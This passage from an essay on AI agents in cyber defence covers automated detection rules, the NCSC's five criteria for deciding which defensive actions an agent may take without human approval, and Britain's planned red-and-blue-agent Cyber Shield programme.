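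Detection rules are a good next choice. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a system by Schwartz and colleagues that turns written reports of attacks into draft rules with 92% precision and 98% recall. Most of the drafts also compile into working searches. The precision and recall figures measure how well the system captured what the reports described. A team would still have to plant attacks to estimate what share of real intrusions the rules would catch.

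Defenders should automate alert closing and hunting later, or at least with more human checking, though automating part of this work may still be worthwhile. A hunting agent that finds one real intrusion a year is useful, as long as nobody treats its empty results as proof that the network is clean. Agents can also practise on simulated networks where the right answers are known. Chona and colleagues built their benchmark so that researchers can use it for reinforcement learning. In Canale's experiment, however, the same kind of training made a model worse at recognising unfamiliar types of attack.

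This order is based on what AI can do reliably, which isn't always what a company needs most. A small firm that writes no software has few bugs to fix, and might gain more from automatic updates and a service that watches its alerts.

### When software acts on live systems

Blocking traffic and isolating machines don't fit neatly into this order, because the result is easy to check but a mistake can do damage at once. The NCSC's framework for such decisions covers five features of an action that a defender should consider. These are, roughly, how many systems it touches (reach), how much harm it could do (impact), how important those systems are (criticality), how sure anyone can be of the outcome (predictability), and whether it can be undone (reversibility).

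Disconnecting one employee's laptop for an hour does well on most of these criteria because it affects one person and is easy to reverse. Changing the firewall rules for an entire hospital does badly on nearly all of them, even though an agent could do it just as quickly. A company might let an agent do the first without asking and require a person to approve the second.

The criteria seem to work best for mistakes that people notice. A wrongly closed alert looks the same as a rightly closed one, so a team may not find out that it has a decision to reverse. Closing an alert could still look like an ideal task to automate, because it affects no service, touches a single record and is easy to undo. Defenders would do well to add a sixth criterion, whether anyone would notice if the action went wrong.

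Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. According to Martin, Chismon also accepts that making autonomous defensive action safe enough remains unsolved, and tells organisations to keep improving their security in traditional ways in the meantime. That advice is hard to fault, although summaries can also fail unnoticed by leaving things out.

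Britain is nevertheless trying to build such a system. In July, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the NCSC was looking for AI partners for Cyber Shield, a programme meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, the plan pairs "red" agents that look for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend against them, and a person would not necessarily need to step in. SecurityWeek lists six capabilities the programme needs, including reliable and explainable AI and coordinated detection and response.

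Pairing red and blue agents could give defenders some of the feedback they lack, because there would be a record of which attacks the red agents carried out. This is planted testing on a national scale, and it has the same weakness, since red agents may not try the attacks that similar blue agents would miss.

Cyber Shield was still at an early stage by the autumn. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of its annual review, describes it as a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response". In September, Chismon had promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence. In October, the NCSC announced a new AI chapter in its research problem book, a collection of open questions for researchers. The chapter may be all or part of that agenda.
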